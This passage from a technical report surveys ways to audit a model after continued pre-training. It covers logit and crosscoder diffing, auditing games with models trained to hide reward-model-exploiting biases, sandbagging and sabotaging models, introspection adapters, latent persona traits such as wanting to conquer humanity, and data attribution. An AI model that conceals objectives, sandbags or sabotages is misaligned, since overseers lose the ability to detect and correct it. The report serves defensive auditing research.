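Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' token scores instead of their activations. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The change in the score of token v after a text x is

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

At each position in a general collection of text, the method finds the K tokens whose scores rose most from the original model to the further-trained one. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these sets. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages and setting K to 100. The auditor needs the token scores of both models but not their weights, and the models must share a vocabulary.

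Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens, K is 2 and the general text provides three contexts. After "She opened the", the original model gives "patient" a score of 1.0 and the adapted model gives it 2.6, a rise of 1.6. The same subtraction for every token and context gives this table:

| Context | "patient" | "daily" | "door" | "Tuesday" | "percent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee met on | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
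| She opened the | +1.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Prices rose by | +0.8 | +1.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

In the first and third contexts, "patient" and "daily" rose most, and in the second, "patient" and "door" did. That gives counts of three for "patient", two for "daily" and one for "door", so the auditor would start by looking into medical language.

This change would almost never show up in ordinary output. Suppose the score of "door" in the second context rose from 8.0 to 8.4. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their scores, so "door" was about 1,100 times as probable as "patient" before training and is still about 330 times as probable afterwards.

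A single ranking mixes all the changes together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the score changes in a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token, keeping only the largest rises and setting the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates M as the product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers. In an example where the columns stand for "patient", "ward", "invoice" and "claim",

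$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0&0\\2&1&0&0\\0&0&3&3\end{pmatrix}}_{M}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{H}$$

Each row of H is a topic, here one about wards and one about billing. Each row of W gives the strength of the two topics in one context. Real data fit only approximately, and the auditor has to choose the number of topics.

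Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in computer code. One of the five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words and the word "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. An auditor can therefore detect the layout of the training text as well as its subject.

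The method also worked on a case of subliminal learning, in which a model had come to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The method's list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry".

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its developers had trained it to believe that reward models, which score answers during post-training, have 52 odd biases, and to act on these biases without admitting it. Using general web text, Diff Mining listed tokens related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" matched a supposed bias towards recipes that contain it.

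A third is a generous count, because some of the matching tokens only name the subject of a bias. "Kotlin" matched a bias about one feature of that programming language, and "math" matched a habit of reassuring users that maths can be difficult. An auditor who had only the list of tokens, which also included "1", "XYZ" and "for", would still have to discover the behaviour. A few matches could also be coincidences, because Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases when they matched them to tokens, and the 52 biases covered many subjects.

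Using different general text revealed other biases. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems produced "odds", which matched a bias about expressing probabilities. The hospital's auditor should therefore run the method on prescriptions and discharge letters as well as web pages.

### Features shared by two models

A crosscoder resembles the sparse autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues used to study preference data, but it learns one set of features for two models together. For a given token, feature i has a single strength f<sub>i</sub> but a separate direction d<sub>i</sub> in each model. The crosscoder reconstructs the activations of model m as

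$$\hat h^{(m)}=b^{(m)}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{(m)}$$

where b is a constant. If a feature's direction has a length of 0.7 in both models, both of them use it. A length of 0.02 in the original model and 0.9 in the adapted one suggests that training created the feature. The auditor then reads passages in which the feature is active to work out what it represents.

Some apparent differences come from training the crosscoder rather than from the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial test in which researchers knew which underlying features the models shared. Shared and exclusive entries differed in how often they were active when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability between random seeds as a known problem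 of sparse autoencoders. It would be sensible to train more than one crosscoder and trust only the differences that recur.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that ordinary crosscoders also struggle to detect narrow changes. They added a term to the training loss that favours directions in which the two models differ. On ten model organisms with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, their version beat other sparse-feature methods but only matched methods that don't learn features. An auditor looking for one narrow change would therefore do better to start with those simpler methods.

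Crosscoders may be more useful for following a long run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints from ordinary pre-training, up to three at a time, to see when linguistic features emerge. This setting is closer to continued pre-training than those of most of the other experiments, although the paper aimed to track how models learn language, not to find a hidden behaviour. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and trained on about 400 million tokens, using one A100 chip.

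### Having a language model describe the difference

An auditor can also give both models the same requests and have a third model describe how the answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers".

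They then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, with a language model as judge. Frequency is the share of pairs to which the hypothesis applies, and accuracy is how often it points to the right model in those pairs. If a hypothesis applies to 100 of the 500 pairs and is right for 80 of them, its frequency is 20% and its accuracy is 80%. Reporting both distinguishes a rare but reliable difference from a common but unreliable one.

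For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. The method also found that the model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Another method, which compared the sparse features of the answers, did about as well overall but missed the change in length. Its hypotheses tended to be more literal. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the language model reported more tables.

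Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and Kempf and colleagues later found that none of the answers stated it. A hospital's auditor should therefore use requests from doctors, which are more likely to bring out the relevant changes. If the adapted model has had no post-training, the auditor can give it half-finished letters instead.

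The scores for these methods do not show which is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers scored activation differences by grading one description per model. They scored another method, which finds the main directions in the difference between two sets of weights, by how many inputs with a planted trigger it caught at a fixed false-positive rate. These two scores cannot be converted into each other.

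### What happens when the training data is mixed

Most of these model organisms had trained on documents about a single subject, whereas a hospital corpus covers thousands. To see how much this matters, Minder and colleagues took 40,000 documents that taught a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web documents. Adding one ordinary document for every ten target documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, none of their agents averaged a score above 2. With twice as many ordinary documents as target documents, steered answers were hardly closer to the training documents than unsteered ones.

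Diff Mining gave better results than activation differences throughout this range, in tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with false beliefs about baking. But Kocher and colleagues also stopped at two ordinary documents per target document. The hospital's rare documents are far more diluted:

| Target text | Other text for each part of target text |
|---|---|
| Both sets of experiments | 0 to 2 |
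| The whole clinical corpus, if a quarter of the training text is replay | 0.33 |
| 3,000 letters with the wrong antibiotic dose, among 10 million documents | about 3,300 |
| 250 planted documents, among 10 million | about 40,000 |

The clinical corpus as a whole is within the tested range, so an auditor might well see from the differences that the model had trained on medical text. That would help an outsider, but the hospital already knows it. Even this trace could be faint, because clinical documents have much less in common than 40,000 documents about one false fact. Minder and colleagues found a weaker but partly readable trace in image-and-text models adapted to a particular field, the closest of their tests to the hospital's case, and little or no trace after general chat training.

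For the antibiotic letters, a negative result would be very weak evidence that the model's behaviour had not changed, because the trace can fade faster than the behaviour. As Minder and colleagues added ordinary text, a small Llama model lost both the trace and some of its belief in the false facts, but the Qwen and Gemma models kept much more of the belief. Souly and colleagues' poisoning attack hardly depended on the planted documents' share of the data, which also suggests that behaviour can persist when ordinary text is added.

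Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned assistants with the base models they were built from, so the differences included all of post-training. Their agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. A narrow change can therefore be detected alongside a much broader one, at least when the narrow training comes last and all at once.

If all 3,000 letters fell into one of the run's 19 segments, an auditor with intermediate checkpoints could compare the ones on either side of that segment. This would reduce the dilution from about 3,300 to about 175 other documents per letter, which is still far outside the tested range. The auditor could also compare the adapted model with a control model trained on clinical text from elsewhere, which should cancel much of the general medical vocabulary and leave what is specific to this hospital. Using a control model is reasonable, but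 these experiments provide no evidence on how well it works.

Replay can also cause changes. Kocher and colleagues noticed that mixing ordinary web text into fine-tuning often raised the scores of pornographic words. They suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and the web text brought them back. An auditor who found such words in the hospital's model would need a control run with the same replay before blaming the clinical records.

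### Exercises with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective, the original version of the model with 52 biases. Three of the teams discovered the objective.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama and published its training data. They first trained it on plain documents describing the 52 biases, to imitate extra pre-training. They then used preference training to teach it to exploit the biases, and a final stage to teach it not to reveal them. After that stage, several ways of tricking it into confessing almost never worked.

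One sparse feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the training documents. The feature was also active on ordinary text about chemistry and technology, so someone who didn't already know the answer might not have recognised it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* provides the best evidence on what access to the training data adds. It describes an automated version of the original exercise, in which an agent could chat with the model, examine its activations with interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, mainly by correcting the tendency of single agents to stick with an early theory. Anthropic names the interpretability tools and the training data search as key to success. The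 developers also used this exercise while building the agent, so its success rates on other models may be lower.

Searching the data was probably easier in this exercise than it would be in a hospital. The synthetic documents describe the biases outright, so an agent that finds a document describing reward models' preference for recipes with chocolate can explain the odd recipes immediately. A discharge letter with the wrong antibiotic dose wouldn't describe its own error.

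*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests the tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents and half from sample conversations, and all of them were then trained not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.

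With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write the openings of many documents, which the target model then continued as plain text. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs, presumably because the openings led them to produce more text like their training data. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On those models, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

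This is encouraging for auditing continued pre-training, where the adapted model has also learned from plain documents. But every document these models learned from described the hidden behaviour, so we can infer little from the audits' success rates about finding 3,000 letters among 10 million.

The agent also sometimes failed to reach the right answer despite good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Its sparse features pointed to competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor should therefore record a tool's findings separately from the agent's conclusions.

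Other exercises show that an audit's success depends heavily on whether the model hides its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent work together to examine five models. They identified all three that sabotaged Anthropic's work and cleared the two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did. Kocher and colleagues recount an exercise with models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests, in which the auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

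### Asking the model what changed

The simplest approach would be to ask the adapted model how its training changed it, but models answer this badly without help. To improve their answers, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one Llama model, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained a single set of LoRA weights that, when added to any of these copies, made it describe its own behaviour. An auditor can add the same weights to a new fine-tuned version of that Llama model and ask how its training changed it.

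On AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for continuing documents, which would reduce the lead to about one percentage point. On the model with 52 biases, the add-on brought out 16, compared with two without it. None of 100 answers from the model mentioned the aim behind the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models.

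The add-on also produces false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that hid some of their abilities, 33.0% of the answers described hidden abilities of some kind, as did 15.8% of the answers from models with other hidden behaviours. One such answer is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor needs to know how often the add-on reports the same problem in models that don't have it.

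A hospital would mostly want to know about changes that nobody intended. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied such changes in 213 public fine-tuned models, most of which were not built for safety research. They measured how each model's responses to harmful requests had changed, then trained add-ons to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table shows the add-ons' accuracy on models and types of request they were not trained on.

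| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking with the best add-on | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking directly was less accurate than guessing. The add-on beat always giving the most common answer by 8 percentage points for Qwen and by less than one for Gemma. The add-on was more accurate on familiar types of request, at 72.6% for Qwen and 60.6% for Gemma, but the most common answer was also right more often on those requests, at 64.6% and 53.7%.

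Both groups worked with models fine-tuned by LoRA or similar methods, and an add-on trained on such small changes may not work after full continued pre-training. To build an add-on for the hospital, the auditor would need many versions of the same original model with known changes, ideally from continued pre-training on different corpora. Until someone tests such an add-on, an auditor should use a model's description of its own changes only to decide what to test next.

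## Effects that appear only after later training

Suppose the hospital's corpus includes thousands of letters from one clinic, whose doctors write briefly and prescribe antibiotics for colds. An auditor asks the original and adapted models about colds, and each recommends antibiotics in 5% of its answers. The developer then trains the adapted model to answer briefly, using examples that never mention antibiotics, and its rate rises to 30%. The same training raises the original model's rate only to 8%.

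This invented case is a latent effect, a difference between two models that tests do not show now but that the same later training brings out. Let B(M) be how often model M shows a behaviour, and T(M) the model that results from putting M through later training T. The amount that T brings out is

$$L_T=\left[B(T(M_{\text{adapted}}))-B(T(M_{\text{original}}))\right]-\left[B(M_{\text{adapted}})-B(M_{\text{original}})\right]$$

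Here it is (30 − 8) − (5 − 5), or 22 percentage points. The effect counts as latent only if the second bracket is close to zero. Otherwise, the auditor could have seen a difference from the start. Here too, token probabilities can reveal a change that doesn't show up in sampled answers.

A hidden trigger, by contrast, needs only the right prompt, because the adapted model already has the behaviour. Testing the adapted model on the original model's abilities can also reveal forgetting immediately. Later training can itself cause forgetting, but this cancels out in the formula if it affects both models equally.

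### Gains that only fine-tuning revealed

A flat test score can hide a change in a model, and early evidence of this came from ordinary pre-training. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned a series of checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, each on 6,000 examples of a task. Without fine-tuning, the model's score on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, stayed flat throughout pre-training. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones, so the extra pre-training had taught the model something useful that the direct test could not detect.

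Fine-tuning did not help on tasks the model had already learned during pre-training, such as the common-sense test HellaSwag. The experiment used one small model and more of the same general text, and it measured skills, so it did not test whether a new corpus can have a latent effect on how a model behaves.

### Out-of-context reasoning

The proposed mechanism is that a model learns associations from documents, for example that a certain character has several traits, and later training on one trait brings out the others. This relies on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training data that do not appear in the prompt. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this ability by fine-tuning models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers every question in German. The models then had to answer as Pangolin without having seen examples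 of its answers, and larger models did better. *Tell, don't show* (2023) points out that such reasoning may happen while the model answers or earlier, during training. In either case the model does not write the reasoning out, so a monitor cannot read it.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether descriptions also affect later training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers describing three chatbots, including one called Axolotl that uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained this model and an ordinary GPT-4o in seven rounds, on answers with more and more such words. The model trained on the descriptions reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while the ordinary one took all seven. They found no significant difference with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

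Imran and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may infer a description from the examples and then recall which chatbot it belongs to. Alternatively, training may have stored the name and the traits close together, so that activating one activates the other. The first explanation fits only part of the evidence, because the model called itself Axolotl less often in the later rounds even as it behaved more like Axolotl. Imran and colleagues ran this experiment with only one chatbot.

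*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants. On this view, post-training assembles the assistant from personas that the model has already learned. If so, strengthening one trait of a persona could also strengthen its other traits.

### Traits that come out together

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction directly in *Behavioral Couplings*, using three invented characters with two traits each. Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The second character is an alien who is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and the third likes owls and acacia trees.

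For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. Hahm and colleagues mixed these with about the same number of words of ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture by next-token prediction. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two traits. To measure each trait, they sampled 100 answers to ten questions and had another language model judge them. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B expressed the trait that was missing from the fine-tuning data.

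| Training | Rate of the other trait |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Examples of one trait only | 0% |
| Documents, then examples of one trait | 49% to 93% |
| Documents, then examples of a similar trait that was not the character's | 0% to 10% |

The second row shows that the fine-tuning examples alone do not cause the effect, and the last row shows that not just any fine-tuning will produce it. For example, when the model was trained to show an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, it stated the goal of conquering humanity in only 10% of answers. A second model, gpt-oss-20B, also expressed the other trait only after both stages. Across the two models, the rates ranged from 23% to 93%.

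A conventional check after the first stage would have missed this because both traits were at or near zero, mathematics scores had barely changed, and general knowledge scores had fallen by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The associations could also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. No document linked whisky to the rubber-duck style, but after training on that style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. An auditor who read every document separately would not find this connection.

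The association did not always work in both directions. Training the model to discourage friendships never made it use the rubber-duck style, perhaps because the training answers were in an ordinary style.

These experiments show that plain documents can cause latent effects, but not how often ordinary corpora do. The documents stated the associations far more explicitly than most text would. For the owl-lover, the instructions for writing the documents specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. About half the training text was about the character, and Hahm and colleagues leave testing large, realistic mixtures to future work. Discharge letters, by contrast, would show a clinic's habits without describing them, and other clinics' letters might contradict the association.

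### When later examples fit two motives

Developers can also use this mechanism deliberately. In model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, a developer first trains a model on documents describing how it should behave, then fine-tunes it on examples. The documents are meant to influence what the model learns when those examples fit more than one explanation.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this influence is. The researchers invented a shipping office that assigns crews to trading runs and trained models on documents about its dispatchers. In one version the dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules, and in the other they maximised profit. After instruction tuning, every model received the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. The researchers then tested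 the models on cases where the two conflicted.

When trained on 190 million tokens of documents, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter in 90% of cases if the documents were about the charter and chose profit in 92% if they were about profit. The final examples were identical, so the difference came from the documents.

Changing 164 of those examples, or 2%, to favour profit cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. But in conversation the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, which is another reason not to rely on a model's account of itself.

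The size of the effect also depended on the kind of later training. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the charter-trained version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model was 34 percentage points more likely than a control to follow the charter. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points. Most of these results come from a single run per setting, though Baines and colleagues saw the same sensitivity to conflicting examples in several models.

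### What survived post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to ordinary continued pre-training. They tested whether documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems affect how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and had trained on about 550 billion tokens. In some versions, they continued pre-training for another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents about AI and half from earlier training text. In others, documents about AI made up about 1% of the text throughout pre-training.

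All the models then received the same post-training: instruction tuning on about 4 billion tokens, followed by preference training. Each test question described a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training.

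| Documents added | Article questions: before / after | Textbook questions: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% / 34.9% | 39.6% / 29.2% |
| Misaligned AI, in the extra billion tokens | 73.5% / 45.7% | 67.9% / 39.0% |
| Aligned AI, in the extra billion tokens | 0.9% / 15.2% | 0.6% / 12.6% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout pre-training | 50.8% / 26.9% | 40.1% / 19.0% |

The effects of the extra billion tokens were already obvious before post-training, which then weakened them. On the article questions, post-training shrank the gap between the model trained on misalignment documents and the model with no added documents from 28.8 percentage points to 10.8. For the alignment documents, the gap shrank from 43.8 points to 19.7. An auditor who tested only the model before post-training would have overestimated how much of the change would reach users.

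The last row is closer to a latent effect. Before post-training, the model trained on misalignment documents throughout and the model trained without them made misaligned choices at almost the same rate on the textbook questions (40.1% and 39.6%). After post-training, the first model's rate was 10.2 percentage points lower than the second's. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to suppress. An auditor should therefore not assume that bad documents will make the final model worse.

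This comparison has weaknesses as evidence for a latent effect. The two models already differed by 6 points on the article questions, and the documents were part of the original pre-training. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the gap may be chance variation between runs.

Other experiments have produced mixed results on how long such effects last. In Tice and colleagues' models, they survived another 728 million tokens of harmless training on code and multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made all four of the main models broadly misaligned, regardless of their pre-training data. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the advantage from documents about compassion for animals disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Baines and colleagues report that in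 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason, but that in an Anthropic experiment, some persisted through reinforcement learning.

### Putting both models through the same training

To look for latent effects, an auditor should put the original and adapted models through the same post-training, with the same examples, order and settings, and compare them before and after. Comparing the hospital's finished assistant with the one the original developer released would not be enough, because the developer probably used a different post-training method.

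Including the control model trained on neutral text helps, because any further training may change how a model responds to post-training. Suppose the control's rate of recommending antibiotics for colds rises from 5% to 10% after the training in brief answers. Then 2 points of the 22-point gap between the adapted and original models would come from further training in general, and 20 from the clinical corpus.

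The compute required depends mainly on the length of post-training. At the speed of the German medical runs, 4 billion tokens of instruction tuning would take about 740 chip-hours per model. To measure random variation, repeating it three times for each of the three models would take about 6,700 chip-hours, or three and a half times the hospital's original run. Preference training would add less, since it took Tice and colleagues about 30 chip-hours per model, on newer chips.

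A shorter recipe can reduce the compute this takes. Baines and colleagues needed only 100 million tokens of instruction tuning to get assistant-like behaviour, and with that much tuning the nine runs would take about 170 chip-hours. However, a short recipe may leave effects that a full one would remove, so the auditor should confirm any important finding with the full recipe.

If the developer has already chosen a post-training recipe, the auditor should use it. Otherwise, it makes sense to try at least one recipe based on worked examples and one based on reinforcement learning, since their results can differ greatly. The auditor should also check whether the recipe contains examples of the behaviour under test. If 2% of examples can reverse a preference, a recipe that directly teaches correct antibiotic use may hide the corpus's effect. The audit result would then be accurate for a hospital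 that uses this recipe, but not for one that omits those examples.

An auditor without a recipe can try grafting, which Baines and colleagues used for their reinforcement-learning experiments. It adds the weight changes from continued pre-training to an assistant that the original developer has already post-trained:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_{\text{assistant}}+\left(\theta_{\text{adapted}}-\theta_{\text{original}}\right)$$

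Grafting takes almost no computation, but it skips the post-training that might bring out a latent effect. A graft shows how the two sets of changes combine, but not how post-training would have changed the adapted model. It is mainly useful as a starting point for further training, which is how Baines and colleagues used it.

### Later training that nobody tested

An auditor cannot test every kind of later training that users will do. This is a serious objection because the effects Hahm and colleagues found were selective. An auditor who trained the model to take an interest in artificial intelligence would have seen no sign that training it to take an interest in quantum mechanics would bring out the wish to conquer humanity. An attacker could exploit this. Hahm and colleagues cite work by Thibaud Gloaguen and others, who optimised a model so that harmful behaviour appeared only after someone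 fine-tuned it.

Auditors can limit their claim to the post-training recipes they tested, and report that no difference appeared under those. This is practical for a hospital that keeps its model private and does all the post-training itself, since it has only a few recipes to test and can repeat the comparison when it changes one. It doesn't help a developer who publishes the weights, because other people may post-train the model with recipes the audit didn't cover.

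If the auditor can collect a representative sample of the ways people fine-tune similar models, the earlier rule for random samples applies. If 30 randomly chosen fine-tuning runs reveal no harmful effect, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such runs would reveal one in the same tests. The rule does not apply to attackers, because they would not choose their fine-tuning at random.

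The auditor can also use the corpus to choose which trainings to try. The auditor could look for traits that often occur together, such as a clinic's brief style and its prescribing habits, then train the model on the harmless trait and test for the other. To find chains of traits, the auditor would have to follow links between documents, and the number of possible chains grows quickly with the number of traits.

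Auditors can use prompts to screen for more traits without further training. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the document-trained models to show one trait, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, compared with none from models not trained on the documents. This makes it harder to distinguish a latent effect from a hidden trigger, but an auditor could try hundreds of instructions with the compute needed for a few training runs. Adding a trait's direction to the model's activations also worked, though only at some layers and strengths. Hahm and colleagues already knew which traits to look for, so it is unclear how well either method would find an unknown association.

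Once an auditor has found an association, the developer may be able to remove it. Hahm and colleagues trained their models to assign lower probability to answers that showed the unwanted trait. When the models were later trained on the other trait, the rate of the unwanted one fell to 0% in all three cases.

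## Estimating which documents caused a behaviour

To correct the hospital model's antibiotic advice by changing the training data, the developer needs to know which of the 10 million documents caused it. A control run tests one suspected cause at a time. The run without the 3,000 discharge letters showed that they explain little of the change, but it didn't indicate which documents to test next. Training data attribution instead gives every document an influence score, which estimates how much that document changed a particular output.

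### What an influence score estimates

Let m(θ) be the log-probability that a model with weights θ gives "once" as the next word of an unfinished prescription. The true effect of document d is

$$m(\theta_{\text{all}})-m(\theta_{\text{without }d})$$

A positive value means that the document made "once" more probable. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a strict version of this definition. They repeat the run with the same batches in the same order and drop the document only from the update that included it. Otherwise, removing one letter could move every later document into a different batch, and the result would include the effect of that reshuffling.

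Measuring this effect for every document would take 10 million extra runs, and the results would still be too noisy. In the invented control run, removing all 3,000 letters lowered the probability of "once" from 0.60 to 0.55, a drop of 0.087 in log probability, or about 0.00003 per letter. Across repeats of the full run, that probability ranged from 0.52 to 0.66.

Most methods also assume that the effect of removing a group of documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bergson*, their paper on an open-source attribution library. Duplicates can break this assumption. If either of two copies of a letter is enough to teach the model a dose, removing one copy has no effect, but removing both would change the output.

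### Causing, containing and resembling

A document can contain a statement, or resemble the model's output, without having caused that output. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured this difference on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million web passages. For each of about 5,400 facts, they retrieved the top ten passages with three methods: BM25, a standard search formula that matches shared words; Gecko, which matches similar meaning; and TrackStar, their own method, which estimates influence on the model's output.

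They then checked whether any of the ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
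| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar was much worse than BM25 at finding passages that stated the fact, but its passages moved the model over 2.5 times as much. The second test favours TrackStar because it measures the effect of a single training step, which is close to what an influence score calculates. Still, the passages show how a text can support an answer without stating it. One said that a poet was born in Amsterdam, which supports the guess that his native language was Dutch. For a question about where an Ethiopian named Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage described a different man called Alemayehu.

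In the hospital's case, notes about other medicines that patients take once a day could play the same role.

### The influence function

The influence function estimates a document's effect without retraining the model. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

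Suppose training has reached the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over N documents. Each document d still pushes the weights in the direction that would lower its own loss, but the pushes cancel out. Document d's push, g<sub>d</sub>, is the negative gradient of its loss.

1. Removing document d upsets the balance. The remaining documents now push the weights by −g<sub>d</sub>/N.
2. The weights move until the pushes balance again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian matrix H describes. A steep curve stops the weights after a short distance, and a shallow one lets them move further. The movement is approximately −H<sup>−1</sup>g<sub>d</sub>/N.
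3. The query gradient g<sub>q</sub>, which is the gradient of m, gives the resulting change in the output. Multiplying it by the movement gives the effect of removing the document, and reversing the sign gives the effect of having included it:

$$I(d)=\frac{1}{N}\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_d$$

An example model has two weights and 100 training documents. The query gradient is (2, 1), so raising either weight makes "once" more probable. The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, so H<sup>−1</sup> multiplies a vector's first component by 0.25 and its second by 2. Document A pushes the weights by (3, 0.5) and document B by (1, 2).

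$$I(A)=\frac{2(0.25)(3)+1(2)(0.5)}{100}=0.025\qquad I(B)=\frac{2(0.25)(1)+1(2)(2)}{100}=0.045$$

Removing B should therefore lower the log-probability of "once" by 0.045, which would reduce a probability of 0.60 to 0.574. Removing A should have less effect, because A pushes mainly on the first weight, which the other documents strongly constrain. Ignoring the curvature would make A look more important than B, because the dot product with the query gradient is 6.5 for A's push and 4 for B's.

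### Approximations for large models

For an 8-billion-parameter model, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Practical methods replace it with something smaller.

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and scores each document by the dot product g<sub>q</sub>·g<sub>d</sub>. Long documents tend to have large gradients, so they rank near the top whatever they are about. Dividing each gradient by its norm removes this advantage. When Chang and colleagues made this correction on a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten rose from 11% to 36%.

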